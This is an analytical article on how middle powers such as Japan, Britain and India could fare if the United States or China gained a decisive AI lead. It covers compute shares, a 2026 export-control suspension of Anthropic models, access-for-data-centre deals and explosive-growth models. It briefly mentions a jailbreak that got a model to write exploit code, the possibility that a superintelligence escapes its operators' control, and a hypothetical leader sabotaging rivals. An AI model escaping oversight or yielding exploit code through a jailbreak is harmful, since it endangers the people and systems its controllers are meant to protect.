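# The position of middle powers if one state gains a decisive AI advantage

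## What middle powers are and what a decisive AI advantage would be

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a middle power is a state with substantial economic, technological or military weight that does not lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. The United Kingdom, Japan, France, South Korea, Canada and India are standard examples. The United States leads the field and China is second. Writers on strategy have begun to ask what would happen to other states if one of those two pulled so far ahead that none of them could contest its position. Allies and bystanders might share in the gains, but they might also come to depend on the leader for their industry and defence, and lose most of their say over their own affairs. Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible, and people disagree partly because they mean different things by it.

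### An uneven group

Middle powers are alike mainly in what they lack. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among the "middle AI powers", all hoping for an advantage in some part of the technology. Those parts are chips, data centres, energy and talent, which are very different resources.

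The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan hold chokepoints in the chip supply chain, which are steps with few suppliers that buyers cannot quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). South Korean firms are leading suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and Japanese firms supply wafers, materials and production equipment.

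A firm may have its headquarters in one country and its factories in another. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. It records nine positions for companies headquartered in Switzerland, but only one for production there. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four through production on its territory, including contract chip assembly and testing. Neither headquarters nor production in a country proves that its government controls the activity, and that control matters a good deal if the government hopes to use the activity in bargaining.

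Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, an asset that does not depend on AI. The Gulf states have capital and energy, which data centres need in large amounts. Chatham House, a London institute, cites the United Arab Emirates as a country that aligned itself with the United States from a position of strength. The UAE was the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project. States such as Spain and Poland have sizeable economies and armed forces but no nuclear weapons, no large surplus of capital to export, and no hard-to-replace part of the chip supply chain.

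Having one kind of asset does not make up for lacking another. Japan's Noetra, a venture building AI models for robots and factories, can draw on decades of data from Japanese production lines. But its planned computing cluster will run on about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the cluster will therefore remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

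### What would make a lead decisive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Definitions of both terms vary. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require AGI to match the most competent humans rather than the average worker, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defines superintelligence only in terms of economically relevant work. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade.

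The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "decisive strategic advantage" its first explicit definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether a single AI project might get far enough ahead of its competitors to "achieve complete world domination". Later writers applied the idea to states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines the advantage as the ability to secure preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. A state's lead is therefore decisive only if the state can get its way against all other states and keep that ability.

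History has no clear case of a state passing both. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant proposed the American atomic monopoly after 1945, arguing that an early campaign against Soviet cities might have won the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Participants also discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. A few hundred men with better weapons brought down empires of millions, but they were helped by imported disease and by large numbers of local rebels, who wrongly assumed they would keep a favoured place afterwards.

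An AI lead might become decisive militarily, economically, or through control of access. The military route depends on new weapons and defences. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), which surveys expert opinion, lists what believers in this route expect, including missile defences good enough to undo mutual nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and massed drone swarms. A state with such tools could stop every rival AI programme by force or threat, and so make its lead permanent.

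On the economic route, the leader's economy outgrows all others as AI and robots take over work that used to require a large population. Forethought, a research group, gives an example in which the United States produces 99 per cent of world output.

Control of access is a less dramatic form of advantage. If other countries' hospitals, factories and armed forces run on models that belong to the leading state's companies, its government can get its way by threatening to cut them off, without using military force or growing its economy any faster. Government action has already interrupted access to AI models. In June 2026, an American export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users until Washington lifted the controls, according to Brookings.

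### Why a lead might grow, and why it might not

Technological leads usually shrink because followers copy the leader. Some expect a lead in AI to grow instead, because AI systems could take over AI research. Human researchers now choose the experiments, while AI systems write much of the code. As AI does more of the work, the speed of research depends less on how many experts a company employs and more on how good its AI systems are and how many copies it can run. A better model then helps the company build the next one sooner. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine" conclude that whoever automates AI research first, even by a small margin, will widen its lead faster and faster.

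This conclusion depends heavily on acceleration. Suppose the follower always reaches the leader's present level six months later. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower (2 to the power of 6/12). If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the leader becomes 64 times as capable (2 to the power of 6), even though the follower is still only six months behind. If the leader also has more computers to run its AI researchers, the lag will grow too. But if the difficulty of finding new improvements grows faster than AI systems' ability to find them, the doubling time lengthens again and the ratio falls back towards one.

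The main question is whether automated research would speed up without soon hitting a bottleneck. Physical work is the obvious candidate, because a chip design still has to go through a factory, and a weapon through procurement, testing and training. According to the dominance doctrine, AI would also speed up the design and production of chips, but that would still depend on how fast anyone can build and equip a plant.

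Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers to others, is another obstacle. Rivals can hire staff away, steal a model's parameters, or use distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a better one's answers. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues believe espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

Rivals close behind would be automating their own research at nearly the same time. Katja Grace argued in 2014 that until an AI project does most of its own improving, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be advancing at a similar pace. In the same discussion, AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

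### Where things stood late in 2026

Computing power, or compute, is the input to AI that outsiders can measure best. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, the processor used as the standard unit, and finds that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated on 27 October 2026, from customs records, that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 per cent for all other countries. India's share is 1.6 per cent, according to the Hindi-language news site ABP Live.

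The American share is rising. The United States took 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch data reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is larger when measured by number of chips, at about 18 per cent, but many of its chips are weaker models. An older and much-repeated Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 per cent. That estimate measured the performance of computing clusters, not the flow of chips, so the difference between its 15 per cent and the newer 10 per cent is not evidence of a Chinese decline.

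Counting AI compute by territory misses foreign ownership, cloud rental and smuggling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and because they run data centres abroad, some of the compute in other countries is American-owned. Chinese firms also use machines outside China. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented cloud capacity supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute, and Washington has moved to close that channel. Smuggling may have brought another 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, according to Epoch's median estimate, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

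Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* judges that smuggling is unlikely to bring China the millions of chips it would need to narrow the gap much. Domestic production cannot fill the gap soon either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The United States leads China by much less in models than in computing hardware. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a round-up of other people's estimates, puts the American lead in models at about six and a half months. It puts the difference between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, though a small difference in votes may hide a large difference in the ability to finish long and difficult work.

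Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are even harder to compare with the frontier. Brookings calls the Chinese ones "near-frontier" and notes that they cost little to obtain. If the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, they trail the American frontier by at least as much as the best Chinese models do, so their lag would be at least six and a half months. Small open models can still do well on tests. Stanford HAI found that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters, on several benchmarks. But middle powers would still need computers to run these models, and most have few.

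The relative importance of the gap in models and the gap in computing power depends on how far AI research is automated. While models are easy to copy, American and Chinese models may remain close in capability even if the gap in computing power grows. Once progress depends on how many automated researchers a country can run, computing power will matter more, and the United States has about seven times as much as China.

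### Doubts about a decisive lead

*Demonstrating Restraint* calls the technical possibility of a decisive advantage "deeply uncertain". One source of uncertainty is how far AI itself will progress. Segal notes that many leaders of AI companies expect larger models and more compute to keep producing predictable gains, perhaps reaching superintelligence within three to five years, while other researchers are sceptical. Under what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", AI could automate a large share of human work and make the leading state richer without giving anyone a weapon that prevails over all others or changing the balance of power.

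Even if superintelligence arrived in one country first, rivals would still have their factories, spies and armies. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. Christiano thought others were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start taking theirs. His point applies only partly to states, since the United States and China have their own armies, but a large lead in production still would not by itself make a state safe.

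It is also unclear who would hold the advantage. The dominance doctrine assumes that a superintelligence would stay under its operators' control. Rendall and colleagues think it might not, in which case the AI itself would be at the top of the hierarchy and the winning state would have gained nothing. The operators are companies, and Segal observes that private firms hold most of the knowledge of how to build frontier models and have no settled balance with the American government, which fell out with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons in late 2025 and early 2026. Forethought expects American companies to come first but still regards the race with China as open.

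These are good reasons to think a permanent lead over every other state is less likely than those who predict it suppose, but they should reassure middle powers much less. Only an extraordinary lead would be decisive against China, which has its own models, chips and nuclear arsenal, while an ordinary lead could be decisive against a country whose economy runs on foreign models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers should compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, a race they could even lead. To compete, they would need others to give them access to frontier AI.

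## How a leading state can give or withhold access to frontier AI

Foreign users of American frontier models almost always access them over the internet, on servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company, and have no copy of their own. The developer can therefore end the service at any moment, and a government with authority over the developer can make it do so.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian messaging system that banks use for international payments, disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure. Frontier AI has few hubs, and most of them are American companies.

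### From a finished model to a foreign user

In his essay *Cut Off* (May 2026), Leicht expects new American models to be released in stages. Security agencies would get a model first, then trusted companies that can use it to repair their defences, then customers who pass checks on their identity and intended use. Everyone else would get access last, mostly through limited products such as chatbots, and by then the staged release of the next model would have begun.

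According to Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an executive order of June 2026 gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before public release. Officials can also delay a release just by asking. That same month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, limited access to a small group of vetted partners, and shared their details with the authorities, according to a Reuters report cited in TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

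At the second step, the developer draws up the list of trusted partners, but the US government can object to it. At the third, the developer or its cloud supplier can refuse a customer, and the Commerce Department can require a licence for the service. Nationality matters as well as location, because under the American rule on "deemed exports", giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that this rule can apply to a foreign employee whose office software automatically passes requests to a controlled model.

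This control continues after general release, because a chatbot open to the whole world still runs on the company's servers. It ends only if the model's parameters are published, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. A middle power can keep a model out of its own market at any of these steps, but it has no legal way to bring one in.

### The access crisis of 2026

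In early April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Leicht notes that the first partners included no firm or government from outside the United States. When Anthropic told the US government that it planned to widen access, officials intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power.

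Anthropic later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. They lost it less than two weeks afterwards, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It put Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, on general sale and limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before release, according to the security news site teiss.

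Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times (2026) reported from Bloomberg's copy. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available.

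The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence if they see an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. According to Just Security, Commerce had fairly regularly sent such "is-informed" letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that it stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

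The stated reason was the same risk of diversion, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, but the letter gave no supporting facts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, though, allies could already get the ability to find these vulnerabilities from a Chinese company when the directive denied them Fable 5.

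Neither the diversion risk nor the jailbreak fully explains why the ban covered friendly governments. A worldwide rule stops a buyer in a third country from passing access on to Beijing, but it is a very blunt way to do so. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the choice of the military-intelligence rule odd. On 18 June members of Congress asked for the order's factual basis in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

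The US order limiting foreign access deprived allies of a defensive tool as well as a commercial one. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described uncertainty among allies whose cyber capabilities the loss had stunted. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the order as a security measure for "international partners and allies", among others. In GZERO's *What is the "AI race" anyway?*, Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group said fear of renewed controls had become an argument for running Chinese open-weight models on one's own machines.

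Access came back to Americans first. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, according to Reddie (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days of controls, he dropped it for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in all destinations. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 was back only at a set of US organisations when the controls ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about Glasswing's international partners, who no longer needed a licence but still depended on Washington's informal consent.

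As part of the settlement, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more coding requests that are harmless. It also promised officials expanded early access to new models and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Washington thus gained more information about Anthropic's models and their misuse, as well as proof that it could cut off access to them. Anthropic's published commitments to the government included no guarantee or notice period for foreign customers.

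### Why access might become scarcer

A month before the directive, Leicht argued that three mutually reinforcing pressures would restrict access. Security is the most familiar. Developers and officials worry about misuse, theft of a model's parameters, and distillation. A company with six months to recover its research costs before imitators catch up has good reason to be selective about its customers.

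Limited computing capacity can also restrict access. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, so its makers want to sell it everywhere. But every answer from a frontier model uses processors that could have served somebody else. Greater efficiency will make today's best model cheap next year, but by then the best model will be a newer, more expensive one. Leicht expects a shortage to create pressure to serve American buyers first, much as supporters of the proposed GAIN Act wanted to give them first refusal on American chips.

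The third pressure is political, because officials who control who gets a model can ask for something in return. Leicht points to the Trump administration's habit of breaking deadlocks in trade talks by threatening to withhold intelligence. The events of June are weak evidence for this, since Washington settled with Anthropic over safeguards and not with allies over trade. More suggestive evidence comes from Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. In it, the State Department said that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, while substantively engaging in initiatives with a competing vision. Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and a Chinese-inspired organisation within weeks of each other.

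A common reply to Leicht is that a cut-off only delays access, because open-weight models follow within months. Most Chinese developers publish their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so the delay is roughly as long as China's lag behind the United States. Waiting half a year does little harm to a tax office or a school. The delay matters more in cyber defence or financial trading, where a model has to compete with the opponent's, and one that was excellent in January may lose to one released in June.

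The delay could also grow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely by distilling models and reusing methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies held back new models for longer, their Chinese competitors would have less to learn from. Restricting access would therefore worsen the middle powers' outside option (what they would have without a deal). Leicht adds that Chinese firms seem to be retreating from open publication. Open-weight models do protect middle powers against a short cut-off, but that protection is much less certain if the cut-off is long.

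### Carnegie's four worlds

The harm from a cut-off depends on conditions that nobody can yet predict. Winter-Levy and his co-authors build a grid from two of them: the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

Fast AI progress and a large premium on frontier models lead to a scenario called Chokepoint World. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, developers learn to block distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has the motive and the means to ration access. A state without frontier models needs a way to make cutting it off harmful to the United States, such as a position in the chip supply chain.

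The names of the other three worlds suggest how each combines the speed of progress with the size of the premium. Tiered Access would combine slow progress with a large premium. A state would still want admission to a high tier, but it would have time to negotiate, and an older model would stay useful for longer. Transform or Die would combine fast progress with a small premium. The leader would have little to withhold, and the danger for a state would be adopting AI too slowly while competitors rebuilt their firms and ministries around models that everyone could get. Adopt for Advantage, with slow progress and a small premium, looks the mildest. A country could do well there by applying cheap models in industries it already understands.

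The paper acknowledges that the two variables are linked, because heavy use of computing power may produce both rapid progress and an advantage for the leading country. If so, Chokepoint World and Adopt for Advantage are more likely than the other two. A country could also face different worlds in different sectors, with a large premium in cyber defence and hardly any in routine office work. The paper describes the restrictions of June 2026 as the beginnings of Chokepoint World, though Washington lifted them within weeks. It recommends supply-chain leverage because this would be useful in almost every future, especially those where AI most threatens middle powers.

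### Data centres in exchange for access

A country without a hard-to-replace part of the supply chain might still have land and electricity. Leicht proposes that allies trade these for access. The host government would offer favourable terms, such as subsidised or guaranteed power. In return, an American cloud company or AI developer would pay for a data centre and sign a contract to always supply the host with frontier capabilities. Forethought favours a similar exchange and adds that the developer would have a further motive, because secure capacity abroad would give it more leverage in disputes with its own government.

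The contract is more reliable than a promise alone because each side can hurt the other. The host can cut the power if the company breaks the contract, leaving its processors idle. If the host breaks it, for example by raising the price of electricity, the company can withhold its models, and other investors will hesitate to come.

Washington is not a party to the agreement between the company and the host country. If the US government forbids the service, the company has to obey, and the host can punish only the company. Leicht responds that companies facing such losses would lobby hard against restrictions. But they would also want compensation for the risk. Suppose a company invests $10 billion, sees a one-in-ten chance that Washington will force it to break the agreement, and could save half its investment by moving the processors elsewhere. Its expected loss is $500 million, and the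 host's subsidies must be worth at least that much. The more damage the host can threaten, the more it has to pay to attract the investment. Leicht accepts that the incentive must match the risk and is optimistic that the two sides can agree on an amount.

The June directive gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but this did not prevent the order. Hosting a data centre would not have exempted an allied country either, because the licence requirement covered transfers within a country as well as exports to it. However, Anthropic was already in dispute with the administration, and several large cloud companies with money at stake abroad might have more influence.

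The economist Cristina Caffarra objects to the whole approach in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She mocks the idea that Europe must beg for access with permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks, and predicts further capture by American companies. She also rejects the premise that frontier models are the core of all economic value. Her criticism is strongest if frontier models turn out to be worth only slightly more than cheaper ones, because the host country would then have overpaid for access.

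The United Arab Emirates offers a partial comparison. Its Stargate data centre was under construction in Abu Dhabi by November 2025, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). Leicht's host bargains with a company, whereas Chatham House treats the Emirati arrangement as alignment with a superpower. The UAE gets advanced technology quickly without bearing the full cost of developing it. Its investments reinforce American dominance, which gives Washington a reason to keep the arrangement going, but only as long as American priorities stay the same. Chatham House warns that a junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if those priorities shift, and may have to accept standards and regulations from the superpower that it would not have chosen. Most allies with only land and electricity to offer could not match the UAE's capital.

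## How an AI lead could enlarge one economy and drain others

A country that keeps its access to frontier AI still has to pay for it, and most of the money will go to companies in the leading state. The leading state's economy could also grow so much faster than the others that it ends up producing nearly everything. Even if that never happens, a foreign company's AI could replace local workers. Part of their former pay would then leave the country, and the government would lose the tax on it.

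### Growth that rises with size

Large economies have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history. American output is about eight times British output, and if both grow at the same rate, that ratio will not change. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI could change this if robots can also do physical work. At present a country can spend its income on more machines but can't buy more people to work them. With AGI and capable robots, it could buy labour too. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output, and the growth rate would keep rising.

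Davidson illustrates this with a simple formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k is a constant that determines how strongly growth depends on size. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Output becomes infinite when kY0t reaches 1. No real economy could produce infinite output, so at best the formula describes a period of growth before shortages of land, energy or raw materials slow it.

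Suppose two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40 and neither trade with nor copy each other. When the larger bloc is 90 per cent of the way to its limit, its kY0t is 0.9 and its output is 60 / (1 − 0.9), or 600. At the same k and t, the smaller bloc has a kY0t of 0.6 and an output of 40 / (1 − 0.6), or 100. A lead of 1.5 to 1 has become a lead of 6 to 1. The lead is 2 to 1 at the halfway point and about 51 to 1 at 99 per cent, so most of the divergence comes near the limit, where the formula is least believable.

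### Trade, dependence, copying and precedent

One objection Davidson considers is that the formula treats each country as sealed off, when in fact countries trade. If two countries trade freely, each can draw on what the other produces, so the size of the trading bloc is what matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the rest of the world could form a bloc with the other three-quarters and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others.

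Davidson thinks the United States might pass that threshold through its lead in AI. He cites Britain, whose share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share is already 25 per cent, too large to rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3. That is a share of 73 per cent, close to his own figure of about 70. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so which bloc middle powers join could decide whether anyone passes the threshold.

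No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent, and could threaten a break to demand trade terms that preserved its lead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. Davidson thinks that, with growth that fast, it might accept a short slowdown to gain dominance.

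This result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone loses the same proportion of output. If the leader's output fell by two-thirds, from 60 to 20, and the others' fell by only half, from 40 to 20, the lead would be gone. A leader that relied heavily on foreign chip equipment might well lose more than its suppliers.

Davidson is more convinced by the objection that the leader's technology would spread to other countries. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century because adopting a technology is easier than inventing it. AI methods have spread too. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods, and a single graph in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Buyers can also take apart robots and chips to see how they work. To stop this spread,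 a government would have to forbid its own companies many profitable sales, making the country poorer in order to gain a larger share of the world economy.

Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, which makes diffusion harder to prevent. Davidson imagines workers in Germany following instructions from American AI systems to build new and better robots with their existing machines. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. The United States might have the best AI while most of the new industry grew abroad.

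The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. If 100 people each own an equal part of the economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. The 51 might foresee this and choose not to form the bloc. Davidson answers that a common ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that if the winner is a single country, its government can stop a faction from breaking away. This should not reassure an ally much, because the United States would already account for nearly half of a bloc with slightly more than half of world output. A modest further gain would let it outgrow its allies too.

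Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop AI technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc extending export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also attempt this. The winner could then make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

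### Whether a short lead could be enough

Some readers replied that a leader might need to block diffusion only briefly. In their scenario, a company gets superintelligence six months before anyone else. It keeps its best technology for itself, sells ordinary AI services, and spends the revenue on materials and labour to build robot factories that can build more robot factories. By the time competitors have comparable AI, the company owns more industry than all of them and no longer needs their money.

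How far an AI lead could enlarge one economy relative to others depends on how fast its factories can multiply. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion and supposes that a single company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to overtake everyone else. If its capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion and succeeds. If doubling takes three months, it reaches only $8 trillion. If doubling takes a year, which was Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AGI, it reaches $1.7 trillion. He later added that AI that had improved itself well beyond AGI might build much faster, which would make the scenario more plausible.

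Existing companies could slow the leader down. If its lead were only six months, ASML could refuse to sell to it and wait for the company in second place to catch up. A superintelligent competitor might try to steal ASML's designs, but much of what ASML knows is in its employees' heads or on machines with no internet connection. The leader could buy from ASML's suppliers instead, but rebuilding the production line would use up months of its lead. Its strongest option may be to sabotage the runner-up. If that kept the runner-up from ever getting comparable AI, the short lead would become a long one and might be enough, because ASML would have nobody else to wait for.

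### What economists expect

Most economists expect much smaller effects on growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey run from October 2025 to February 2026, 69 leading economists gave a median forecast of 2.5 per cent annual growth for the United States. They put a 14 per cent chance on a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030, in which AI can run a business like a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for 2050 was 3.5 per cent annual growth.

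If the United States grew at 3.5 per cent a year for 25 years and the rest of the world at 2.5 per cent, the American share of world output would rise from 25 to about 30 per cent. An economy growing at 3.5 per cent doubles in 20 years. Davidson says that for one country to become nearly the whole world economy, its output would eventually have to double every couple of years.

The disagreement is therefore only partly about how capable AI will become. Even when asked to assume AI and robots close to those Davidson has in mind, economists expect growth at a rate the United States last sustained for a decade in the 1990s. They argue that power plants and robot factories take years to build, that businesses are slow to reorganise, and that an ageing population and trade wars would also hold growth back. But they are far from certain, and their 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 in the rapid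 scenario runs from 1 to 7 per cent.

Other estimates vary even more. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, lists studies in which AI raises the level of GDP by about 1 to 45 per cent, mostly over ten years. Its title refers to the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The paper mostly sets aside AGI, though it cites a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that growth could reach 45 per cent a year if machines could do every human task. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a calculation by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, who infer from investment in data centres that GDP could be between 5 and 58 percentage points higher by 2030. Their method assumes that companies keep building until another data centre would earn no profit, so its accuracy depends on how well the companies judge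 future profits.

### Who gets paid

Suppose the German factory in Davidson's example earns an extra €100 million a year by using American AI, and the AI costs €5 million to supply. If one company controls the only suitable model, it can charge almost the full €100 million. If several companies offer equally good models, they will undercut one another until the price is close to €5 million. The factory then keeps most of the gain, at least until rival factories adopt the same AI and cut their prices.

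The price of AI models depends on how many companies compete to sell them, even if all of those companies are in one country. The United States could have a decisive lead while three American companies sold equally good models to foreigners at low prices. A government that wanted more money from foreign buyers would have to restrict the companies' sales or make them act together.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, expect competition among AI developers to last. A business can switch from one AI model to another by changing a setting, whereas a Facebook user can't easily leave because friends and contacts would stay behind. When they wrote, a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output cost $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. The cheaper model limits what Anthropic can charge. Developers also have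 to put their revenue into the next model to stay ahead. The paper compares them to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its earnings on keeping its lead, and needed rescuing by 1980.

Much of the profit from spending on American AI is expected to go to the makers of scarce hardware. AI chips used 9 per cent of the output of TSMC's N3 manufacturing process in 2025 and are forecast to use 90 per cent by 2027. South Korea's memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, also profit. A rush of such spending would therefore enrich only the few middle powers with a place in that supply chain.

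In the longer run, they think, most of the gain will go to companies that reorganise their work around AI. A tax authority could already use a model to find suspicious returns, but its use is limited because an official has to justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal. A slightly better model wouldn't change that. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) makes the related point that the idea of an AI race is misleading when applied to countries, although the leading companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight for customers.

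This is a good description of a market in which several developers have models of similar quality, but a weaker guide to what happens if one company's AI improves itself and leaves the others behind. Garicano and Saa-Requejo recognise this extreme case and propose that middle powers insure against it by pooling their money to build an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. One reader of their essay objected that if AI models are becoming a cheap commodity, Europe should buy them and not spend public money on joining an unprofitable fight. A shared model would be worth having mainly if the market stopped being competitive or the leading state began to ration access. But it would do little to hold down prices if it were too far behind the frontier, and another reader, citing an American government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, replied that Chinese open models appear to be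 falling further behind.

### What happens to the tax base

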